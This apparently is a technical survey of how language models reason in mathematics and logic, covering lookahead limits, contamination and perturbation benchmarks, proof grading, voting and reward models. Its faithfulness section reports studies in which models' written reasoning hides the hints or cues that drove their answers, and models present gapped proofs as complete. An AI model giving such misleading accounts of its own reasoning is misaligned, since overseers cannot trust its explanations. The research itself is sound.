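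Progress slowed as training went on, and Huang and colleagues fitted curves to estimate its limit. In the Pythia family of models, which differ mainly in size, the estimated limits were 51 for 410 million parameters, 82 for 1.4 billion and 235 for 2.8 billion. This counts against the earlier suggestion that scale doesn't help. But Qwen3-0.6B had an estimated limit of 324, higher than any of the Pythia limits, so size isn't the only factor. Earlier training on text also matters, since the same model had an estimated limit of only 120 when it started from random weights.

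These lookaheads come from problems with little branching. In the main experiments, the deepest problems had one correct branch and one false one. When Huang and colleagues allowed more branches, the lookahead reached with the same computation fell from 128 to 72 with three branches and 64 with four. They also changed the number of properties, so the drop isn't due to branching alone, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying the figure of 256 to mathematics.

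The skill of looking ahead carried over partly to other reasoning tests. A larger Qwen model trained with the curriculum beat one trained without it on 11 of 14 tests, by as much as 14.3 points. On a version of PrOntoQA with longer proofs, the scores were 57.1 and 52.0 percent, both close to the score expected from guessing on the original true-or-false questions. A model can evidently learn to look dozens of steps ahead in one kind of problem and still do poorly on another with a similar logical structure.

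### Reasoning models on DeepRD

None of this training used the long written chains that reasoning models rely on. Rameshkumar and colleagues tested reasoning models, and first showed that NLGraph, a 2023 collection of graph problems, had become too easy. On its hard problems, which require finding a path through a graph, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99 percent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96 percent, compared with 75 percent for GPT-4o and 79 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which lack built-in reasoning. The graphs have 26 points or more, but so many links that the average lookahead is at most about 1.8.

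The DeepRD dataset has 2,220 problems with lookaheads of up to 800. Each problem starts with 2, 4, 8 or 16 possible next steps, except in a separate set of plain chains. The problems come in two forms. In one, the model gets a list of numbered links and has to write out a whole path. In the other, each link is an English sentence with made-up words, such as "If someone is imuack then they are detmi", and the model only has to name the next step of the proof.

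On the proof problems, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at lookaheads between 10 and 64. The ordinary models' accuracy collapsed at smaller lookaheads. With numbered links, the collapse came at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, and it came earlier when the problems had more branches.

On the proof problems, accuracy settled near one half with two branches and near one quarter with four. Picking at random among *B* branches would give the same accuracy, 1/*B*. On a test with only two branches, this could easily look like partial success. GPT-4o had the highest apparent accuracy on hard proof problems while writing fewer than ten tokens on average, which suggests it was guessing quickly. The full version of o3, tested only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, also scored at about the guessing rate, even though it wrote long chains of thought.

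Output limits explain little here, though they are the main point of dispute over Shojaee and colleagues' puzzles. The reasoning models rarely reached those limits, and their chains of thought tended to get shorter on the hardest problems.

### Poor planning or missed facts?

A model can fail to find a path because it chooses badly or because it loses track of the links. R1's chains of thought can be read, so Rameshkumar and colleagues examined 40 of its failed attempts on numbered graphs with lookaheads of 300 or more. In half of them, R1 answered that no path existed, and in the other half it gave a wrong path. Some attempts contained more than one kind of error.

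| Error | "No path" (of 20) | Wrong path (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a link partway through the search | 15 | 13 |
| Overlooked a link from the starting point | 5 | 3 |
| Invented a link | 2 | 16 |

In one attempt, R1 searched for links from point 860. It identified the correct link, to point 227, but then wrongly rejected it as missing from the list. The search procedure was reasonable, but this error ruled out the correct branch. R1 then explored the wrong branch without further mistakes and concluded that there was no path.

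Other results support this. The models' failures on plain chains, which require no planning, almost disappeared when the links were listed in path order. The difficulty was therefore in finding each link in a shuffled list. Accuracy collapsed sooner on the English problems than on the numbered ones, although both use the same kinds of graph and the English problems ask only for the next step. The search is no harder in English, but the prompts are much longer and state rules in eight different ways.

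Branching also makes the list longer. A problem with a lookahead of 64 needs at least about 128 facts if it has two branches, and over 1,000 if it has 16. DeepRD's results therefore can't show how much of the difficulty comes from choosing among more branches and how much from reading more facts. They are good evidence that the reasoning models of 2025 could not search reliably through long, shuffled lists. They are weaker evidence about planning, and the inspected chains suggest that many of the errors in the numbered problems came from failing to look up facts correctly.

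InstructGPT failed on PrOntoQA by taking a wrong turn among a few facts, and it showed no sign of having considered the other branch, whereas R1 failed because it made mistakes while trying to explore the branches. An outside program that stores and retrieves the facts might help R1, but InstructGPT would first have to be made to look for alternatives.

### Comparison with real proofs

Rameshkumar and colleagues compared their results with NaturalProofs, a collection of mathematical proofs. Half of its proofs have a length of 16 or less and three quarters have a length of 32 or less, which is about where the models collapsed on DeepRD's proof problems. A substantial share of real proofs would therefore be too long for the models to handle.

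But that comparison uses the number of lines in the proof as a substitute for lookahead, which wasn't measured. Rameshkumar and colleagues justify this by pointing out that mathematics nearly always offers another endless chain of deductions, so a blind search would have to continue all the way to the goal. Mathematicians don't search blindly, and one who sees that a statement about all whole numbers calls for induction has ruled out most alternatives before writing a line. A 32-line proof may contain two or three real decisions and a good deal of routine algebra.

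They also made a small change to one line of each sampled proof, such as reversing an inequality, and asked the models to find the error. Accuracy fell sharply as the proofs got longer. Models also reported errors in some unmodified proofs, partly because the collection is noisy. Finding an error in a finished proof requires careful reading but not choosing what to prove next, so this test provides little evidence about planning.

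### Models of 2026

No one appears to have published DeepRD results for the leading models of 2026. In October of that year, Huang and colleagues still cited the 2025 results as evidence that the best reasoning models fail abruptly. Those results don't show whether newer models fail at the same lookaheads, at much greater ones or in a different way.

*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports a related test of a newer model, GPT-5.4, without its chain of thought. The test uses star-shaped graphs, in which several separate chains lead outward from a central point and the model has to pick the one that ends at the goal. GPT-5.4's skill score was at most 0.22 on chains of seven steps and around zero, about the level of guessing, on chains of eight. A person could easily solve these puzzles with pencil and paper by working backward from the goal, and a model that can write out its steps could do the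 same, so the result concerns only what the model can plan before it writes anything.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) comes closer to the question of how models choose among valid steps. It tests 24 models on ProofGrid, a set of 15 tasks that involve writing, checking and repairing short formal proofs. The proofs use abstract symbols, so general knowledge helps little. A checking program accepts small slips in notation and finds the first real error, which makes it possible to distinguish a bad strategy from a good one carried out badly.

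The leading models often had a good strategy but made mistakes when writing out the formal steps. Saparov and He found almost the reverse in 2022, when models mostly wrote valid steps but planned poorly. The task may explain part of the difference, because a line in a formal proof language is easier to get wrong than "Fae is a mammal". The leading models also often made inferences in their proofs that they rejected when shown the same inferences in isolation.

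On a basic task of writing proofs in propositional logic, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94 percent, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49 and GPT-4.1 scored 35. On another proof-writing task, o3 scored 22 percent and o4-mini scored 6. No model solved the hardest problems, some of which require keeping track of many constraints across the whole proof. These problems fill only a few pages, so the number of facts doesn't explain their difficulty, though it may in DeepRD.

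Planning also causes trouble on problems that no one has solved, but in a different way. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for proving open mathematical problems, reports that models usually make a plan and then give it up too easily. When a step proves difficult, the model switches to an entirely different strategy, and over many attempts it never works through the hard part of any plan. Unlike InstructGPT, which kept following a wrong path, these models abandon plans too soon because they can't tell a plan with a repairable mistake from one that can't work.

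## Whether a correct answer shows a sound derivation

ProofGrid's program checks every step of a proof, but most published scores in mathematics count only final answers. To learn what a correct answer shows about the reasoning, some researchers change a problem slightly and see whether the model still solves it. Others ask mathematicians to grade whole proofs, or alter the prompt or the chain to see whether the model used the steps it wrote. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

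### New numbers in old problems

A model may have seen a test problem, or a close copy of it, during training, which researchers call contamination. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its problems have probably reached many training sets. To avoid this problem, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates that keep the story and the steps but vary the names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each problem.

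GSM-Symbolic also includes a harder collection with two extra conditions per problem. In one original problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The harder version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and takes 25 percent off any bill above $10, so the same call costs 0.75 × $24 = $18. Another collection, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that should not affect the answer. Here is the final-answer accuracy, in percent, for 6 of the 25 models.

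| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models imitate steps from their training data rather than reason logically. The losses with extra conditions are weak evidence for this, since longer problems give any fallible solver more chances to make a mistake. The drop from the first column to the second is more relevant because the required steps are the same, but it is much smaller.

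The drop may also be partly due to chance. If a model solves 87 of 100 problems, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 92 percent, a range that just includes Gemma2-9b-it's score on the new versions. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) tested each model separately in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. Only three did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better, but the models as a group showed a slight tendency to do worse.

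Two of those four significant results are doubtful. The published table gives the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7b exactly the same score on the new problems, although their scores on the originals differ by 17 points. The two versions of Llama3-8b also have identical scores on the new problems, despite a 13-point difference on the originals. A copying error seems the most likely explanation.

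Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, an ideal reasoner that understood a question would not get some versions right and others wrong. Ivanova and colleagues reply that people who understand a method still make arithmetic slips, so some variation is expected.

Larger numbers make such slips more likely. One of the original problems involves 62 toys, but its template draws the total from 100 to 500, so it can't generate the original. Ivanova and colleagues estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 86.6 percent of the time with numbers closer to the original, and 82.1 percent with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated difference is under one point.

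Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the arithmetic and thought it too reliable to matter. Gemma2-9b-it got 98.3 percent of its calculations right on the new versions and 98.9 percent on GSM8K. In a problem with four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two percentage points, but the model's accuracy fell by eight. Arithmetic errors therefore seem to explain most of the drop for some models and little of it for others.

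Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reached much the same conclusion in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* after rerunning 20 of the open models. They accounted for the fact that versions of the same problem are about equally hard, and found a significant change for eight models. The new versions do tend to contain larger numbers, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight.

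The remaining explanations differed by model. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a Python program and an interpreter did the calculation, which suggests that weak arithmetic caused the drop. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns learned in training. All 20 models are now old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

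*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shrestha, Kim and Ross, 2025) deals with arithmetic in another way, by counting only logical errors on GSM8K problems with lightly changed numbers. These errors rose by 6 percentage points for Gemma 2 2B and 4 for Mistral 7B, but by only about 1 for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B. They fell by 2 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Some small models evidently rely on the familiar wording, but language models in general do not.

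### Problems written from scratch

Changing a problem's numbers leaves its story intact, so a model could still recognise it. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. They called the collection GSM1k and kept it private.

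The comparison is fair only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. When Zhang and colleagues showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by guessing. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes and 4.1 old ones. The new problems may be slightly easier, so a model that does worse on them probably had an unfair advantage on GSM8K.

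The worst models scored 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorised those problems.

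But contaminated models could still solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Mistral Large was the only model in its family whose score did not drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that its developers removed test problems from the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test.

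### A clause that shouldn't matter

GSM-NoOp produced the largest drops in accuracy in Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiments, and Ivanova and colleagues agree that these drops are significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Their arithmetic is correct, but the problem gives no reason to subtract.

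Exemplars did little to prevent this. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause, so the prompt showed exactly the steps needed. Llama3-8B and Phi-3 did no better than before, although some weaker models improved a great deal.

A reader might reasonably object that mentioning the small kiwis implies they should not be counted. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 replication, tested this objection on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original collection of clauses is not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable new ones, and GPT-5.5 then judged whether each was irrelevant.

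With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. But GPT-5.5 accepted only 117 of them, and with those the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss. In one accepted clause, Luis had taken unpaid days off in February, but the question was about a later month. In a rejected one, three of Qasim's three-point baskets had been reviewed and confirmed as two-pointers, which would change his score.

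GPT-4o improved as much as the newer models after the doubtful clauses were removed, so the wording of the clauses seems to matter more than the age of the model. However, a language model decided which clauses were irrelevant, and it probably makes mistakes on the same clauses as the models being tested. Discarding those clauses would remove some real failures along with the unfair questions. Claude Opus 4.6, as a second judge, accepted 36 percent of the clauses, while GPT-5.5 accepted 12 percent, so the distinction between irrelevant and doubtful clauses is far from clear.

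Some of the original failures are also hard to attribute to ambiguous wording. In another GSM-NoOp problem, the task is to find what Liam should pay now for supplies, given their current prices and the fact that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview calculated last year's prices and answered $261.90.

The replication shows that 2026 models can ignore a plainly irrelevant detail in a school problem. It covers only three models and 117 clauses, so it provides little evidence about the newest systems or harder mathematics.

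### Changes that call for another method

A model that has learned a solution method can apply it again to new numbers. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models detect when the method no longer works. Twelve doctoral students took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and wrote two variants of each. The simple variant can be solved the same way as the original. The hard variant looks almost the same but needs a different, more difficult solution.

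In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three are sitting in a row is 10/120 = 1/12, because 10 of the 120 possible groups are consecutive. In the hard variant, the three present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit directly between the first and third. Of the 720 ordered choices, 20 qualify, so the answer is 1/36.

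Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the problem in half of 20 attempts. It sometimes deduced correctly that all three must be sitting together, but then gave 1/12, the answer to the original problem. The calculation in this chain is also correct, but for a different problem, so a reader can find the fault only by comparing the chain with the question.

| Model | Original, percent | Simple variant | Hard variant |
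|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

All 18 models did much worse on the hard variants, but these are harder by design, so the drop alone isn't evidence of memorisation. The errors are more informative. Huang and colleagues read 20 of each model's mistakes on problems whose easier version it had solved. They attributed 40 percent of o1-mini's and 25 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to a remembered method or assumption that no longer applied. With samples this small, the gap between the two models is weak evidence that they differ in this respect.

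MetaMath-13B, an older model tuned for mathematics, shows much cruder memorisation. It solved 32 percent of the original problems from MATH's training set but only 5 percent of those from the test set. On simple variants of the training problems, its accuracy fell to 7 percent.

### Models with known training data

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what a commercial model was trained on, which makes memorisation hard to prove. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, therefore trained their own transformers on artificial puzzles. Each puzzle applies two operations, one after the other, to a string of letters. "Rotate" moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. "Shift" moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The model's chain of thought is the string after the first operation, and its answer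 is the string after the second.

| Pairs seen in training | Pair tested | Correct chain, percent | Correct answer, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100 | 0.01 |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0 | 100 |

In the second row, every answer is right although every chain is wrong. The model applied the operations in the order it had learned, turning APPLE into NCCYR and then CCYRN. The requested order gives PPLEA and then CCYRN. The two operations give the same result in either order, so grading only the final answers would have given the model full marks.

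In the first row, the model had seen both operations in training, but never two shifts together. It wrote the first shift correctly but got the second wrong. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chains of thought work on problems close to the training data and fail when the task, the length or the wording changes even moderately. For example, models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three and five.

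In a blog post critical of the paper, Goedecke pointed out that the model had only about 600,000 parameters. A later version of the paper partly answers this objection. It reports similar results for models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and for Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B after further training on the puzzles.

The experiment's models differ from real language models in training data as well as size. Training on three pairs of operations does little to make a model learn each operation as a separate rule, while a model trained on varied text and mathematics has seen the same operations in many combinations. Even the experiment's models quickly learned to handle unseen pairs when these made up 0.015 percent of the examples in a second round of training. The experiment shows how the answer or the chain can be right while the other is wrong, but not how often this happens in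 models trained on most of the web.

### Grading whole proofs

A model may pass every test with reworded problems and still be unable to justify its answers. Suppose the question asks for the largest number C such that a/b + b/a ≥ C for all positive a and b. The expression equals 2 when a = b = 1 and 2.5 when a = 1 and b = 2, so a model that tries these pairs might answer 2. This is correct, and the same approach would work for many similar problems, but checking two pairs doesn't prove that the inequality holds for every pair. A proof starts from (a − b)² ≥ 0, rewrites it as a² + b² ≥ 2ab and divides by ab.

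*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu et al., 2025) introduces IneqMath, a benchmark built from olympiad-level inequality problems. The model has to find the best constant in an inequality or say which of two expressions is larger, so a program can check the answer. Language-model judges then check the solution for four faults: generalising from a few examples, skipping a step that needs a reason, relying on rounded numbers, and miscalculating.

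A solution counts as correct only if its final answer is right and none of the judges finds a fault. Of the 29 models tested, even leading ones such as o1 scored below 10 percent by this standard, and scores were up to 65.5 percentage points lower than when only the final answer was checked. The judges can make mistakes, but those mistakes are unlikely to explain most of a gap that large.

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, so the models had almost certainly not trained on them. Human judges with experience of olympiad mathematics graded the full solutions out of seven points per problem, as in the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25 percent of the points, and every other model earned less than 5 percent. Several of these models did very well on contests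 that require only a numerical answer.

The graders found that the models' solutions omitted crucial steps as trivial, or generalized a pattern from small cases without proof. The models almost always presented their solutions as complete. Some models boxed a final answer even when the problem asked for a proof and had no final answer, probably because their training rewarded boxed answers.

Petrov and colleagues also asked language models to grade the solutions. The models' scores were far too high, in some cases by a factor of 20, so automatic proof scores from early 2025 warrant caution.

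The contest has only six problems, so a single one can change a model's score considerably. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader sample, with more than 5,000 proofs written by language models and graded by people. It confirms that final-answer accuracy overstates how often a model's proofs are valid, by an amount that varies between models. Two models with the same final-answer accuracy can therefore differ considerably in how well they write proofs.

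These results come from models available in spring 2025. That July, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote proofs that reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the low scores did not reflect a lasting limit.

### Whether the model used its chain

A valid proof need not show how the model found the answer. Asked for the sum of the first n odd numbers, a model might recognise the pattern 1, 4, 9, guess n² and then write a correct proof by induction, as mathematicians often do. The proof is sound, but it is not "faithful", the term researchers use for a chain that reflects the process behind the answer.

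In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers by adding a biasing cue to the prompt. In one version, they reordered the options in multiple-choice exemplars so that the correct answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave plausible reasons for it, but almost never mentioned the pattern. Cues like this one, or a remark suggesting a wrong answer, lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Changing the cue changed the answers, so the written reasons could not have been the whole cause of those answers.

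In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the chain itself, either cutting it short or inserting a mistake, and then had the model answer from the altered text. If the answer changes, the model was using that part of the chain. The results varied widely by task. Cutting the chain often changed answers on AQuA's algebra problems but hardly ever on easy science questions. Larger models tended to depend less on their chains, presumably because they could solve more of the questions without them.

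A model that gives the same answer after its chain is cut may therefore not have needed the steps, so the unchanged answer is not a sign of deception. Chains are more likely to be faithful in this respect on difficult mathematics, because the model often can't reach the answer without them. For example, GPT-OSS-20B's chains must have contributed to many of its answers on MATH, since its score fell sharply when Ma and Hewitt suppressed them.

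A chain can be necessary for reaching the answer and still omit part of the reasoning. Pan and colleagues describe cases in which a model makes a mistake in its chain, continues as if it had written the correct value, and never mentions the correction. The final answer in these cases is correct but doesn't follow from the written steps.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports a related fault in models' solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students in North America. Some solutions with correct final answers depended on what the researchers call an unfaithful illogical shortcut. The model makes an unjustified leap, for instance from a few cases to all of them, and then writes as if it had proved the claim. A grader would reject such a solution for its gap, whatever the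 model had computed internally, so a test of proofs and a test of faithfulness find the same fault here.

Reasoning models' chains of thought do not reliably show what influenced their answers either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. The hint appeared in the chain of thought in about 25 percent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The questions tested general and scientific knowledge, where a model can easily adopt a suggested answer. A hint's influence would be harder to hide in a long proof, because the steps still have to lead to the result.

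Pan and colleagues argue that a transformer works on a problem in several ways in parallel, through memory, rules of thumb and step-by-step calculation. A chain of thought is a single line of argument, so it can describe at most part of this process. They report in their survey that penalising inconsistent explanations during training did not solve the problem, and models still gave plausible reasons that had not caused the answer.

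Researchers broadly agree that writing out steps improves a model's accuracy but does not necessarily show how the model computed its answer. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute makes both points in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) add in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* that the steps are still useful because a reader can check them one at a time.

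That check is what matters for a proof, because a proof's validity depends only on what is on the page. An unfaithful chain can therefore be a valid proof. Faithfulness matters more when researchers use chains to explain why a model failed. Rameshkumar and colleagues, for example, read R1's chains and concluded that it had overlooked links in the graph. The chains do omit those links, but whether the omissions caused the failure depends on how closely R1's answer followed from what it wrote.

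## Sampling many solutions, voting and scoring

Random sampling can produce different chains for the same question, so a developer can collect many solutions and choose one without changing the model. The choice is easy to automate for word problems with numerical answers and much harder for proofs.

### Voting on the final answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed choosing by vote. Their method, self-consistency, gives the model the usual exemplars, samples several chains, discards the steps and returns the most common answer. If *m* chains end in the answers a₁, …, aₘ, the method returns

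argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a),

where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if chain *i* ends in the answer *a* and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the votes for *a*, and "argmax" picks the answer with the most votes.

In one of their examples, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. PaLM 540B's greedy chain subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40. One sampled chain calculated 60 − 20 − 15 = 25, and another put the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Correct chains reach the same answer even if their steps differ, whereas mistakes tend to produce different numbers.

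The main experiments used 40 chains per question and the same exemplars as Wei and colleagues. Here is the accuracy on GSM8K, in percent.

| Model | One greedy chain | Vote over 40 chains |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| LaMDA 137B | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| Codex (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 |

Five or 10 chains usually gave most of the gain. The variety of the chains also matters. LaMDA reached only 19.2 percent when the researchers instead took a vote over its greedy answers from 40 random orderings of the exemplars.

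Weighting each vote by PaLM's length-adjusted probability for the chain didn't improve accuracy (74.1 percent). The model gave nearly the same probability to right and wrong solutions. The share of chains that agreed with the winning answer was more informative, since it correlated with accuracy on GSM8K.

### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 40 percent of its samples. Whether voting helps depends on how the other 60 percent are distributed. In the middle column of this table, the errors are spread evenly over 12 wrong answers. In the last column, 45 percent of all samples give the same wrong answer, and the remaining 15 percent are scattered over other wrong answers.

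| Samples | Vote is right, errors scattered | Vote is right, 45% agree on one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 85% | 43% |
| 40 | over 99% | 37% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 29% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 4% |

In the last column, a small vote helps slightly because it eliminates the scattered answers. After that, each further sample makes the popular error more likely to win. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that when a right answer has one wrong rival, its chance of winning tends to 1 as the number of samples grows if it is the more probable of the two, and to 0 if it is the less probable.

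Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the accuracy of voting over a set of problems levels off at the share of problems whose most common answer is right. This explains why sampling 40 chains barely helped on Saparov and He's five-hop logic problems.

Voting is risky on questions that are hard for the model. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting backfired on 56.6 percent of the GPQA Diamond science questions for one family of small models and 65.7 percent for another. Agreement among the samples tracked correctness on GSM8K but not on GPQA Diamond, so a large majority isn't always a sign of a reliable answer. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) examined votes over five samples from small Qwen and Gemma models. In 80 to 90 percent of the cases where voting did harm, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes.

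Proofs pose a more basic problem for voting, because two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely match word for word. Counting true-or-false verdicts instead would only measure how often the model labels the theorem true. A program can group texts by meaning, but *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) found that on open-ended text this did no better than taking one sample.

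### Producing a right solution and recognising it

Researchers measure what a model can produce with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled solutions is correct. If each sample solves a problem with probability *p*, then pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Since *p* is unknown, researchers draw a larger number *N* of samples, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random choice of *k* samples includes at least one of them:

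pass@k = 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k).

With 2 correct samples out of 10, for example, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent. Researchers calculate this for each problem and average the results, because starting from average accuracy would give far too high a figure. A model that solves half the problems 80 percent of the time and never solves the other half has an average accuracy of 40 percent. Putting 40 percent into the first formula gives a pass@10 of 99 percent, but the true value is 50 percent.

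In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 MATH problems. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 percent at 100 samples to 98.44 percent at 10,000. They then tried to pick the right answer by voting, by scoring solutions with a model, and by combining the two. Over the same range, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly with any of these methods was from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. Voting can't select a right answer that appears only a few times in 10,000 samples.

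Some of the problems counted as solved were probably solved by lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, which has only 160 million parameters, answered 0.27 percent of the MATH problems correctly on a single attempt, but with 10,000 attempts per problem it got at least one correct answer on 57 percent of them. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, which thousands of attempts can hit by chance. Guessing seems less common on easier problems with a better model. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached the right answer on GSM8K problems, and judged more than 90 percent of them sound.

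Newer models still produce the right answer more often than they recognise it, although the gap is smaller. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition questions. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4 percent of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7 percent of the time. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the right answer in only 43 percent of cases, so even perfect selection would not have fixed most of those errors.

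Ma and Zhang also sampled eight more responses and replaced the winning answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. It worked better to have the model write programs and then run them. When at least six of the eight had to agree, the programs corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. Using a stronger model improved the results of some weaker models, but the combination was never clearly better than the stronger model alone.

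### Scoring whole solutions

A verifier scores each solution separately, so a correct answer can be chosen even if few of the sampled solutions reach it. Best-of-n selection samples *n* solutions and returns the one with the highest score. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues built such a system for GSM8K in three stages.

1. They trained a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the written solutions.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer.
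3. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels from the problem and the solution.

A verifier trained on final answers is called an outcome reward model. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each, this method slightly outperformed a single answer from a trained 175-billion-parameter model, about the same gain as making the model 30 times larger.

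Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator paired with a small verifier did much better than a small generator paired with a large verifier. They suggest that the verifier often used rough rules of thumb instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

### Scoring each step

A final-answer label shows that a solution failed but not where it went wrong. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label individual steps in solutions to MATH problems. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, all written by a model based on GPT-4. To get more information from each label, they mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their current verifier.

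A step could be positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps included technically valid but poor suggestions, much like the steps Saparov and He call misleading. At test time, the researchers could treat neutral steps as good or bad, which affects whether the score penalises poor planning as well as errors.

A process reward model learns to predict these labels and estimates the probability that each step is correct. The score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, while nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.3 give 0.27, so one doubtful step can greatly lower a solution's score. The product also favours short solutions, since 30 steps at 0.98 give 0.55.

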